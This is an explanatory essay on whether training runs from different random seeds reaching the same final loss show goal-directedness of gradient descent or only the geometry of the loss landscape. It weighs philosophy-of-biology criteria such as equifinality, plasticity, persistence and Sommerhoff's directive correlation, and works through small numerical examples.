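# Matching final loss across random seeds: goal-directed plasticity or loss-landscape geometry?

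## What is being claimed when training runs from different seeds end at the same loss?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a body of data. When researchers train the same network several times and change only the random choices, the runs usually finish with almost the same error. Systems theorists of the mid-twentieth century considered reaching the same end from many starting points one sign of a goal-directed process, and by that criterion network training may qualify. The rival explanation is that large networks have so many almost equally good parameter settings that any run would finish at one of them.

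### How a training run works

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single word is ln 8, or about 2.08, if the model assigned it a probability of 1/8, and zero if the probability was 1.

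The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2021), a magazine explainer, compares it with getting off a mountain in thick mist: the walker can examine only the ground nearby, works out which way is downhill, and heads that way. In symbols, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the whole list of parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the step. The computer estimates the gradient from a random portion of the data each time, which is why the usual name is stochastic gradient descent. Far from a minimum the gradient is large and so are the steps, and close to one both shrink, as *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes. The rule contains no description of the place where the run will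 stop.

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, they changed the seed and kept the code, dataset and training settings fixed. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences. They measure stability by the standard deviation across seeds of some quantity, such as the loss on held-out text. Saying that runs end at "the same" loss means that this spread is small, presumably relative to how far the loss fell during training.

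The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each setting of the parameters is the loss there. For example, suppose a network with two parameters multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its only training example has an input of 1 and a target output of 1. The loss is $(ab-1)^2$, and the lowest points form two curved valley floors, made up of every pair of numbers whose product is 1. With very small steps, a run that begins at (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33), and a run that begins at (0, 3) ends near (0.33, 3.02). Both endpoints have a loss of zero, but they are far apart. Only runs that start on the line $a=-b$ fail, because they lead to a level pass between the two valleys, where the loss is still 1.

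This small network is overparameterized because it has two adjustable parameters and the data impose only one constraint. Real networks have the same slack on a far larger scale, so separate runs can reach a low loss with different parameters. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) found that networks that learned well always ended near their own starting parameters and kept clear traces of them. The paper left other architectures and harder tasks to future work. Still, its finding makes the parameters a poor candidate for what the runs have in common at the end.

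### The argument and the reply

Arriving at one end from many starts has an older name, equifinality. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, a dictionary entry, it led the German biologist Hans Driesch to embrace vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a founder of systems theory, argued that organisms show it and physical devices do not. Philosophers who wanted the observation without the vitalism spoke of plasticity. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the definition: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or via alternative causal paths. (In machine learning "plasticity" usually means a network's ability to go on learning, which is a different matter.)

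With that term in hand the argument runs as follows.

1. Training runs with different seeds start far apart in the space of parameters.
2. They end at nearly the same loss.
3. Reaching one end from many starts is plasticity.
4. Plasticity is a mark of goal-directedness.
5. So training is goal-directed, and its goal is low loss.

The reply has premises of its own.

1. In a very overparameterized network, settings with nearly the lowest loss are so common that almost any downhill path ends at one.
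2. The final losses would therefore match whether or not the process had a goal.
3. An observation that one would expect either way is no evidence of a goal.
4. So the match is a fact about the landscape.

No author seems to have published the whole argument. It combines an observation from machine learning with a criterion from the philosophy of biology.

The claim that runs from different seeds start far apart needs care, because the distance between two lists of parameters can overstate the difference between two networks. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list but not the function. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) constructed reorderings meant to bring separately trained networks into a single valley. A valley in this sense is close to what *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) calls a loss basin, a low-loss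 region in which a straight line joins two solutions without crossing a barrier. For fully connected networks of moderate and large width, the evidence favoured a single valley, which the networks already shared before training. For convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, a notable barrier remained. So in at least one class of network, the distance between starting points may mainly reflect how the hidden units are ordered.

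The step from plasticity to goal-directedness is weaker still. On the theory that Tugby describes, a goal-directed system must also be persistent, meaning that it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and continues towards the outcome. Comparing seeds does not test persistence. An experimenter would have to disturb the parameters mid-run and see whether training compensated. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, devised numerical measures of both properties, found them partly independent of each other, and warned that no score on either could settle whether a system is goal-directed. Gerd Sommerhoff also required directive correlation, in which response and circumstance vary together from a common prior cause, and Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The argument therefore fails as a proof, but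 matching losses could still be some evidence of goal-directedness, and the reply has to rebut that more modest claim.

The reply depends on what "common" means. On the map of $a$ and $b$, the valley floors contain infinitely many points, but they are curves and have no area. A point chosen at random on the map therefore has no chance of lying exactly on one, whereas a walker who goes downhill reaches one from almost any starting point. The match between runs is astonishing compared with random points, but routine compared with other downhill walks. Some chance baseline is unavoidable, meaning how often a process with no tendency towards the end state would reach it anyway. Lee and McShea faced the same problem with moving organisms. In one or two dimensions, even a random walk eventually reaches the goal, barring obstacles, so they measured how much longer the path was than a direct one.

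The reply uses the second baseline, which takes the descent for granted. A defender of the argument can answer that the descent itself was the directed part. *The ground of optimization*, an essay from the AI alignment community, calls a physical process an optimizing system if it reliably tends towards a "small set" of target states from anywhere in a wide region of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. Whether the low-loss settings form a "small set" depends on whether one measures what share of all possible settings they make up or how easily a descent reaches them.

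Explanations based on goals and on geometry are also not mutually exclusive. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, explains equifinality, plasticity and persistence together by treating a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states towards which a dynamical system moves. An attractor is a feature of the geometry of the system's possible states, so someone who holds this view can accept every fact about the landscape in the reply and still say that the run has a goal. But Heylighen counts only attractors far from equilibrium as goals, and a run that has settled on a valley floor looks rather like an equilibrium.

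### From natural selection to training, and from training to the network

Biologists and philosophers had this dispute about evolution first. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, lists evolution among seemingly goal-directed systems, along with thermostats, torpedoes and food-seeking organisms, and argues that in all of them an entity moves within a larger structure that contains it. If evolution belongs on that list, training is an obvious candidate too, because researchers often compare the two. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens the random starting weights of an overparameterized network to the variation in a population, and gradient descent to a selective force that amplifies patterns that reduce error. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* makes the stronger claim that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection.

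There is a mathematical version too. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a law derived by Frank that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent alike:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The change in a system's state is a force $f$, rescaled by a metric $M$, plus a bias $b$ and noise $\xi$. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the force is the negative gradient of the loss, the metric is the step size, the bias is zero, and the noise comes from the random choice of data.

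*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* raises an objection to its own thesis: in textbook selection, variation arises blindly and the environment sorts it afterwards, while in gradient descent the gradient biases the variation from the outset. Even if the analogy between selection and training were exact, it would show that training is goal-directed only if selection is, and that is disputed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes Darwinism to rule out a goal for the evolutionary process, but not goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces.

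Okasha's distinction between process and product also applies to machine learning, where it is easy to confuse the claim that training is directed at low loss with the claim that the trained network has goals of its own. Matching final losses bear only on the first claim. When gradient descent fits a straight line to a scatter of points, runs from every start reach the same lowest loss if the steps are suitably small. This process is highly plastic, but nobody would say the fitted line has a goal. A chess network might work towards checkmate from many different positions even if half the runs with other seeds had failed to train. Testing a network for plasticity requires varying the situations it faces after training, whereas varying the seed tests the training procedure.

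Okasha's conclusion would make even the first claim harder to establish. He judges that attempts to define goal-directedness by observable behaviour have failed, and that the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the process. On this view, even very similar final losses could not settle whether training is goal-directed, and we would also have to examine the mechanism.

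### The same what?

The "one end" in the argument could mean at least three things about a trained network. It could be the loss value, which is a single number. It could be the learned function, which maps inputs to outputs, including inputs the network never trained on. Or it could be the representation, the pattern of internal activations that encodes the inputs.

- Network A outputs $x$ and network B outputs $x^2$; both have zero loss, but for an input of 2 they give 2 and 4.
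- Network C computes $x^2+x$ in one hidden unit and $x^2$ in another and subtracts; it has the same function as A and a different representation.

The explanation needed depends on what the runs are claimed to share. If they share only a loss value, the existence of many low points is enough to explain the match. If they also share a function, the explanation must include why training reaches that function rather than another with low loss. The reason could lie in the landscape, the data or the update rule.

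Okasha complains that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. Tugby retells an example from Israel Scheffler in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, but also that it is after a bird. Training runs pose the opposite problem because they do reach an outcome, and they share several outcomes at once. All fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues stopped at step 143,000, but no one calls that number their goal, because the training schedule dictates it.

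The list of three may not be complete. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that two checkpoints, saved states of a network in training, can match in loss, overall weight size and the geometry of their representations, yet still differ in how training would proceed from there. Its proposed criterion is to apply the same interventions to both and compare what happens over a set horizon. The comparison is uninformative if repeating an intervention on one checkpoint produces responses that differ as much as those of two separate checkpoints. This criterion is closer to persistence than to plasticity, since it concerns what a run does after it is disturbed.

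## What did Sommerhoff require of a goal-directed system?

The argument from matching losses treats three lines of thought as one. Driesch and Bertalanffy wrote about equifinality, the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel about plasticity and persistence, and Sommerhoff about directive correlation. Equifinality is not Sommerhoff's term, and his definition requires much more than reaching the same end from many starting points.

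### Equifinality

In the early 1890s Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo, and each cell grew into a complete but undersized larva. He could not think of a machine that would lose half its parts and still make the whole product, and this drew him to vitalism. His 1907 Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen were published as *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908).

Bertalanffy kept the observation and looked for a physical explanation in the way organisms exchange matter with their surroundings. Two sealed tanks with a pipe between them settle at a common water level, but that level depends on how much water they held at the start. A single tank with a running tap and a leak behaves differently. Suppose the tap raises the depth $x$ at a rate $k$ and the leak lowers it at a rate of $c$ times the depth. Then

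$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k - cx$$

and the depth settles at $k/c$ whether the tank began empty or full.

A leaking tank is equifinal but not alive, and Principia Cybernetica Web adds that computer models of equifinal behaviour have blurred the line Bertalanffy drew between organisms and devices. Gradient descent is another non-living process that can be equifinal. If a model has one parameter $\theta$ and a loss of $(\theta-3)^2$, then with very small steps the parameter follows $d\theta/dt = 6 - 2\theta$. This is the tank's equation with $k=6$ and $c=2$, so the parameter ends at 3 from every start.

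The small network with two parameters and loss $(ab-1)^2$ is a mixed case. With very small steps, $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value, much as the sealed tanks keep their total water, so the starting parameters determine which point on the valley floor the run reaches. Apart from the few runs that get stuck at the saddle point between the valleys, training is equifinal in the loss but not in the parameters.

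### Plasticity and persistence

Braithwaite's criterion was plasticity. Lee and McShea class his approach as behavioural and contrast it with Nagel's, which concerns the system's internal workings. On Nagel's account, when a disturbance changes some parts of a goal-directed system, others respond in a way that corrects the deviation. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a homing torpedo. When the target ship moves, the angle of the incoming sound changes, and the torpedo's parts interact to turn the rudder until the torpedo is on course again. Okasha, discussing *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), reports that Nagel's own example was the regulation of the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at 90 per cent.

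In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) combines Braithwaite's plasticity with Nagel's persistence. He proposes that a thing has the goal of reaching a state if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. He imagines a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat's behaviour is plastic because it gets to the food from any entrance, and persistent because it finds another route if someone blocks a passage. A rat that found the food from one entrance but only scratched its ear at all the others would not be seeking food.

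These definitions use "disturbance" narrowly. For Tugby, it is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. Moving the small network's parameters along the valley floor can change them a great deal without raising the loss, so it does not count as a disturbance with respect to low loss. A test of persistence has to make a change that would prevent low loss if training did not compensate for it.

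Plasticity has its own problem, which Kodaj takes from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Almost anything looks plastic if one describes its starting points finely enough. A defective rat that finds the food from only one spot also finds it from spots that differ by one molecule, two molecules, and so on, which gives it many successful starts. Kodaj answers that one must describe the start and the end at the same level of detail.

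Sommerhoff's rule is awkward for the argument from matching losses, where millions of parameters describe the starts and one number describes the end. Using parameters for both gives many different ends, while using the loss for both gives nearly identical starts. An untrained language model usually spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, so with 50,000 possible next words every seed begins near ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Fifty runs that all go from 10.8 to the same final value show repeatability, but not plasticity in the loss. Because changing the seed alone barely changes the starting loss, an experimenter who wanted to show plasticity would have to start runs at widely different losses, for instance by making the initial parameters much larger in some runs than in others.

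One could object that Kodaj's rule is too strict, since we sometimes want to describe the starts finely and the end coarsely. A ferry passenger cares that every route ends in the same port, not which berth the ferry uses. But then the coarsely described end has to be hard to reach by chance, so we again need a baseline.

### Directive correlation

In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would cover human agents, living things without intentions, and inanimate systems. Okasha notes that Nagel approved of this aim. Gradient descent is therefore not disqualified by its lack of a mind. Sommerhoff's definition involves three moments in time.

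1. At the earliest moment there is a common prior cause, which could have taken any of several values. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". The set of values it could have taken is the range of variation.
2. At a later moment there is a circumstance and there is a response. Both would have been different if the common cause had been different.
3. Each value of the common cause therefore produces a matched pair, one response with one circumstance. Every matched pair within the range leads to the goal at the final moment.
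4. Mismatched pairs do not. If the response that belongs to one value of the common cause meets the circumstance that belongs to another, the goal fails to occur.
5. Response and circumstance are independent, in the sense that nothing except the arrangement under study keeps them in step.

Write $R(c)$ and $E(c)$ for the response and the circumstance that follow from a value $c$ of the common cause. The conditions about pairs then say that

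$$R(c)\ \text{with}\ E(c')\ \text{brings about the goal if and only if}\ c=c'.$$

A standard kind of example is a gun that tracks aircraft by radar. Suppose the shell takes four seconds to reach the aircraft's path. The gun must aim 400 metres ahead of an aircraft crossing at 100 metres per second, and 600 metres ahead of one crossing at 150 metres per second. The radar measures the aircraft's speed and the gun sets the lead to match, so the shell hits. If the gun used the 400-metre lead for the faster aircraft, the shell would pass 200 metres behind it.

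The clause about mismatched pairs excludes hits that don't depend on the aim. A shell with a blast radius of a kilometre would bring down either aircraft with either lead. The gun would still be equifinal, because it would reach one result from varied beginnings, but its adjustments would no longer explain the result. In these terms, the landscape reply to the argument is that low loss may be so large a target in a very big network that the details of the updates hardly matter.

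The table sets Sommerhoff's items beside the gun and a training run.

| Item | Tracking gun | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior cause | The aircraft's speed when the radar measures it | The seed |
| Circumstance | The aircraft's speed when the gun fires | The starting parameters |
| Response | How far ahead the gun aims | The sum of all the updates |
| Goal | The shell meets the aircraft | A final loss below some stated value |
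| Range of variation | Speeds that the radar and the gun can handle | Seeds from which the run trains successfully |
| Independence | The barrel could point anywhere, whatever the aircraft's speed | A computer could add any update to any parameters |
| Mismatched pair | The lead for one speed with an aircraft at another | One run's updates with another run's start |

If training is directed at low loss, the evidence has to lie in how training runs, not in the engineers' desire for a low loss. Tugby explains that theorists in this tradition treat a designer's intentions as neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. He cites a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that a weapon could be organised so that it kills innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

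The seed only loosely fits the role of the aircraft's speed at the moment of measurement. That speed affects two things by separate routes, the aircraft's later speed through the air and the gun's lead through the radar. In a training run, the seed sets the starting parameters, which then help determine every update. If each step uses all the data, there is no order to shuffle, so the seed affects the updates only through the starting parameters. The circumstance (the starting parameters) then causes the response (the updates).

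Some experiments fix the starting parameters and use the seed only to change the order of the data. The response then varies while the circumstance stays the same, so these runs cannot show directive correlation between starting parameters and updates, though we may learn a lot from them about noise in training.

The timing also doesn't fit, because Sommerhoff compares a response and a circumstance that exist at the same moment, whereas the starting parameters come before the updates. Dividing the run into single steps fixes this, with the current parameters as the circumstance and the next update as the response. Training then looks more like the homing torpedo, which keeps taking new measurements until it arrives, than a gun, which fires once on an old measurement.

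Independence is the hardest of Sommerhoff's requirements to apply to a training run. Nagel took a requirement of this kind from Sommerhoff under the name "orthogonality", though they defined it differently, and Okasha calls it "somewhat obscure". In a training run, the current parameters, the data and the update rule together determine each update, which looks like the opposite of independence.

However, the gun's equipment also calculates the lead from the aircraft's speed, as it must to hit the aircraft. Independence must therefore mean that the link between response and circumstance belongs to this particular mechanism, and that without that link any response could have gone with any circumstance. If independence ruled out every link, no successful mechanism would pass. Training arguably passes, because the gradient is calculated by code, and a programmer can reverse its sign so that the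 same starting point leads to updates that increase the loss.

Someone who favors the loss-landscape explanation will answer that downhill motion is a law of the system, so reversing it is like reversing gravity. The dispute over independence therefore depends on whether the update rule is a part of the system or a law that the system obeys. It seems more natural to call it a part, because it is code that people edit. But then any program that moves a number towards a target would also satisfy Sommerhoff's condition, which makes the condition much less selective for software than for physical things.

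### Swapping updates between runs

The mismatch clause is easy to check on the loss $(\theta-3)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient descent step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. A run that starts at 0 makes updates of 0.6, 0.48, 0.384 and so on, which sum to +3. A run that starts at 5 makes updates of −0.4, −0.32 and so on, which sum to −2. Swapping the two totals would put the first run at −2 and the second at 8, so both would miss the minimum at 3.

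| Start | With a total update of +3 | With a total update of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ends at 3, loss 0 | Ends at −2, loss 25 |
| 5 | Ends at 8, loss 25 | Ends at 3, loss 0 |

Only the matched pairs reach the minimum. The swapped updates are worse than no training, because they raise the losses above their starting values of 9 and 4.

The same thing happens with any two starts. A run that begins at $p$ needs a total update of $3-p$, and one that begins at $q$ needs $3-q$. If the run from $p$ receives the update meant for $q$, it ends at $p+3-q$, where the loss is $(p-q)^2$, the squared distance between the starts. This loss is small when the starts are close together, such as 0.01 for starts at 0 and 0.1. If the goal were any loss below 0.02, either of those runs would reach it with the other's update, so the clause is a meaningful requirement only with a stated tolerance and a wide enough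 range of starts.

This is only a bowl, yet it satisfies the mismatch clause. Ashby, the British cyberneticist, evidently saw how close simple equilibrium is to directive correlation. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his notebooks, lists pages from 1958 on which he put the idea into set theory and a 1961 entry on "getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation". Nagel used his independence condition to keep a marble in a bowl from counting as goal-directed.

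A landscape with many solutions can also satisfy the clause. On the loss $(ab-1)^2$, the run from (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33), a total update of about (0.02, 0.33). For the run from (0, 3), the update is about (0.33, 0.02). If the updates were swapped, the first run would end near (3.33, 0.02), where $ab$ is only about 0.06 and the loss is about 0.88. The loss is 1 at the start and 0 with the matched update. By symmetry, the other run would do equally badly. Both swapped updates miss all of the infinitely many points of zero loss, so having many solutions is not enough to make low loss comparable to the gun's kilometre-wide blast.

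Differences between starts weaken the clause when the updates need not take them into account. Suppose the one-parameter model has a second parameter added that doesn't affect the loss. Starts of (0, 1) and (0, 7) then both need +3 in the first parameter and no change in the second, so swapping their updates changes nothing. The responses are the same even though the circumstances differ, so these runs are not an instance of directive correlation. An overparameterized network's seeds could differ in many such irrelevant ways, and counting every seed as a new challenge would then exaggerate how much the updates had to adapt.

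On a large network, an experimenter could do the swap using parameters saved at the start and end of two runs. It would very probably fail, because hidden units in the same position tend to have different functions in different runs, so an update that suits one set of units will not suit the other. Reordering the units first might reduce this mismatch. A failed swap would be good evidence that each update fitted its own starting point, but the swap also fails for the bowl.

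### Seeds and disturbances

Varying the seed alone can establish equifinality in the loss, and also plasticity over the range of starts the seeds produce, if the end is described coarsely. For directive correlation, the varied seeds supply the matched pairs, and the swap supplies the mismatched pairs after the runs end. Comparing seeds can't settle whether the update rule is part of the system or a law governing it. Establishing persistence normally requires a disturbance during the run.

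Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size is an exception because it has no memory. A run moved from 2.5 to 10 continues exactly as a new run would from 10, given the same data at each step. Lee and McShea similarly note that their measure of persistence can be understood simply as the tendency to move towards the goal from any point. With plain gradient descent, varying the seed would therefore also test persistence if the seeds started runs everywhere a disturbance could push them.

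Seeds do not do that in practice. The usual initialization methods draw starting parameters from a fixed distribution, and a disturbance can easily move a half-trained network to parameters those methods would never produce. Common versions of gradient descent also keep a running average of past gradients, and many shrink the step size on a schedule, so two runs with the same parameters can continue differently.

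The bowl also shows the effect of a step-size schedule. Suppose a push moves the parameter to 10 when ten steps remain. With a step size of 0.1, the run finishes about 0.75 from the minimum, with a loss of 0.56. If the schedule has already reduced the step size to 0.01, it finishes about 5.7 away, with a loss of 33. Training under such a schedule compensates much better for an early push than for a late one. Even a perfect match between seeds would not reveal this, because an undisturbed run has almost no error left to correct in its late steps.

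### Runs that miss

All these criteria rely on success, so observers who rarely or never see a system reach its goal lack the evidence to apply them. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. He credits Lowell Nissen with the label "trial and success" for such theories, and Israel Scheffler with an early statement of the objection. His example of persistent failure, taken from the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and his colleagues, is a machine with undamped feedback that keeps overshooting its target and never recovers.

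Training has an exact counterpart. On the loss $(\theta-3)^2$ with a step size of 1, a run starting at 0 jumps to 6, then back to 0, and alternates forever with a loss of 9. With a step size of 1.1, the overshoot grows and the loss rises from 9 to 12.96 to 18.66. Every update still points downhill, and the feedback is the same kind as in the run that succeeded. A criterion based on arrival assigns no goal to the failed runs, while one based on the feedback mechanism, such as Rosenblueth's, assigns them the same goal as the successful run. At a step size of 1, runs starting at 0 and 6 also have exactly matching losses, so a match is not a sign that training worked.

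Lee and McShea report Douglas Ehring's objection that Nagel's definition cannot handle goals that are impossible from the outset, because it requires the system to be able to adjust itself to reach the goal. If the next word in a text is equally likely to be any of eight words, no model can average a loss below ln 8, however long it trains. So a language model whose goal was zero loss would have no goal by Nagel's standard. A defender of the definition can set the goal at the lowest loss the data allow, but usually nobody knows that number, so observers cannot tell whether runs with matching losses have reached it or have all stopped at the same higher loss.

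Success also leaves the goal ambiguous when two outcomes always arrive together. Kodaj's answer is to engineer a situation in which one occurs without the other. Okasha retells an example from Larry Wright that works similarly. Plankton change their depth over the day, and both light and oxygen vary with depth and sunlight. Wright argued that experiments with artificial light could show that the goal is to keep the light constant, even if the behaviour's function has to do with oxygen. (Okasha thinks the function is more likely something else, such as avoiding predators, but this does not affect the method.)

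In the small network, successful runs end with both a low loss and a gradient of zero. Runs that start on the line $a=-b$ end at the level pass, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not low. By Kodaj's method, zero gradient is therefore the better candidate for the goal, though nobody who trains a network wants it for its own sake. These starts are vanishingly rare, and a slight push off the line sends the run down into a valley, but the gradient is zero at the bottom of the valley too, so the push doesn't make low loss the better candidate.

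The usual answer to the problem of failure is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole is after a mouse if it would have pursued one that appeared. Likewise, the run on the pass would have reached a low loss from a slightly different start, and the bouncing run would have reached it with smaller steps. Experimenters can test such claims more easily than the cat's observers can, because they can restore the saved parameters, change one thing and see what happens.

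They still have to decide which changes to allow. Tugby finds that the most obvious counterfactual definitions either meet counterexamples or become vacuous. A definition could become vacuous in training if it allowed any change to the code, because some change would have given every failed run a low loss, even a run whose rule was to add 1 at every step. Changing the starting point leaves the procedure the same, but changing the step size arguably creates a different procedure. If so, the success of the new procedure is no evidence about the goal of the failed run.

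## Why is a marble in a bowl a problem for these criteria?

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back. That makes it plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom of the bowl, yet hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls such things equilibrium systems because they tend towards a steady state. A damped pendulum is another. The equilibrium problem, as he calls it, is to find a condition that excludes the ones without goals.

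Excluding every equilibrium system would wrongly exclude the regulation of water in the blood, where the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, which keeps the concentration steady. Nagel refused to accept every equilibrium system because nearly all processes would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. People's interest in where a system ends up does not determine whether it has a goal either. Bedau points out that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

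### Training as a marble in many dimensions

The comparison with training is closer than a metaphor. Put the marble in a shallow bowl full of thick syrup, so that it cannot build up speed. Its position $x$ then changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,\nabla h(x)$$

where $h$ is the height of the bowl at each point and $k$ depends on the marble's weight and the thickness of the syrup. Replace the height with the loss and the position with the parameters, and this is the path that gradient descent follows when its steps are very small.

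The landscape reply to the argument from matching losses is therefore the equilibrium problem in millions of dimensions. Gravity and the shape of a bowl are enough to explain why marbles released from different sides finish at the same height, without giving the marbles a goal. According to the reply, the update rule and the shape of the loss landscape explain the matching losses in the same way. Having many solutions makes a network's low final loss less surprising, but the same difficulty would arise in a landscape with only one solution, as it does for a bowl with a single lowest point.

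Defenders of the argument need a difference between training and the marble. Nagel thought the marble was too simple, and he required independent variables, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he examines several versions of the requirement. He does not discuss gradient descent, but each version is easy to apply to it.

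### More variables and more forces

Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. This requirement excludes the marble and the ideal pendulum, but not a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, or one that hangs from a balloon and is subject to slightly weaker gravity as the balloon rises. Bedau thinks these are no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. A marble in a bowl floating on a pond and rocked by waves would also meet the requirement.

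If every training step uses all the data and the same step size, the current parameters determine the next update, so training fails this test, as the ideal pendulum does. Having millions of parameters doesn't help, because if each coordinate counted as a separate variable, the marble would pass too, since its north-south and east-west positions can vary independently. Stochastic gradient descent does pass, because the random choice of data does not depend on the parameters. Each random portion of the data has a slightly different loss landscape, so the surface changes during training, much as waves tilt the floating bowl. It would be odd if this randomness made training goal-directed, because a programmer could then remove the goal by using all the data at every step.

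Requiring a goal-directed system to have two independent restoring forces would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, which only gravity returns to rest, but not the blood, which has both kidneys and muscles. It would still admit Bedau's counterexample, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding a magnet to a pendulum doesn't give it a goal.

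In training, the number of restoring forces can depend on how the data are arranged. Suppose a model's output is a single number $\theta$, and it has two training examples with targets of 2 and 4. The average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta-2)^2+(\theta-4)^2\right] = (\theta-3)^2+1$$

and each example pulls the parameter towards its own target. Between 2 and 4 the pulls oppose each other, and they balance at 3. Now replace both examples with one whose target is 3. The loss becomes $(\theta-3)^2$, which has the same slope everywhere, so every step of the run is the same as before. A run with two restoring forces and a run with one follow identical paths.

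We could require the restoring forces to be coordinated, which would exclude the magnetic pendulum because gravity and magnetism do not work together. But Bedau notes that this would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly to the concentration of water and not to each other. He adds that certain complex equilibrium systems would meet the requirement without having goals. The loss $(ab-1)^2$ suggests how that could happen. For a given error, the push on $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the push on $b$ is proportional to $a$, so each correction depends on the other parameter. But a marble in syrup on a shallow surface of that shape would get the same pushes, because the coordination comes from the curvature of the surface.

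Another version requires the forces that deflect the system to be independent of those that restore it. All the pendulums fail, because their restoring forces balance the forces that disturb them. Every goal-directed system that works properly also fails, since balancing disturbances makes it persistent. Training fails too, because its corrections depend on its errors. On the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, moving the parameter from 3 to 10 produces a gradient of 14, and moving it to −4 produces a gradient of −14. If the corrections were independent of the errors, a run would reach a low loss only by luck.

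### The governor and the shattered bowl

Nagel required the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent, but after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised this condition, Nagel made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms spun by a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because no law of nature links the two. Nagel added that if such a law existed, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

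This version favours training over the marble. On the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, with the parameter at 10 and a step size of 0.1, the next update is −1.4. A programmer could disconnect the gradient, and the next update could then be +5 or zero. Programmers regularly do this when they adapt a trained network to a new task, by "freezing" some of its layers so that those parameters stay fixed however large the error becomes. Nobody can disconnect a marble from gravity in this way. Lee and McShea give a related reason for Nagel's verdict on the ball in the bowl. They say it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another.

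Bedau replies that someone can break the bowl. Without the bowl's sides, a marble rolls away when pushed and does not return. So the balance between disturbance and correction depends on the system's structure as well as on the laws of nature, as it does with the governor. The marble in its bowl therefore passes Nagel's revised test, as does any other equilibrium system that one can take apart.

A defender of Nagel could question whether breaking a bowl is like disconnecting a governor, since the disconnected arms can take any position at any engine speed, whereas a marble on a flat floor has no restoring force. Replacing the bowl with a flexible sheet on adjustable pegs removes this difference, because someone can then combine any position of the marble with any slope beneath it. Changing the training data reshapes a loss landscape in much the same way.

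A better defence is that one can alter training in two places. Changing the data alters the slope, and changing the code alters how the run responds to it. With the marble, one can alter only the slope, because gravity always pulls it downhill. Requiring that the response be removable would admit the governor and training but exclude the marble. However, it would also admit one of Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, which swings above an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. Being able to switch off the magnet's pull doesn't give the pendulum a goal. The editable update rule therefore distinguishes training from an ordinary marble, but not from every system without a goal.

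Like Sommerhoff's independence requirement, Nagel's test depends on whether the update rule counts as part of the system or as a law. Nagel saw that views about what is goal-directed can change. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), he recalled that people before Newton had regarded the fall of bodies as goal-directed. He left open whether the line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

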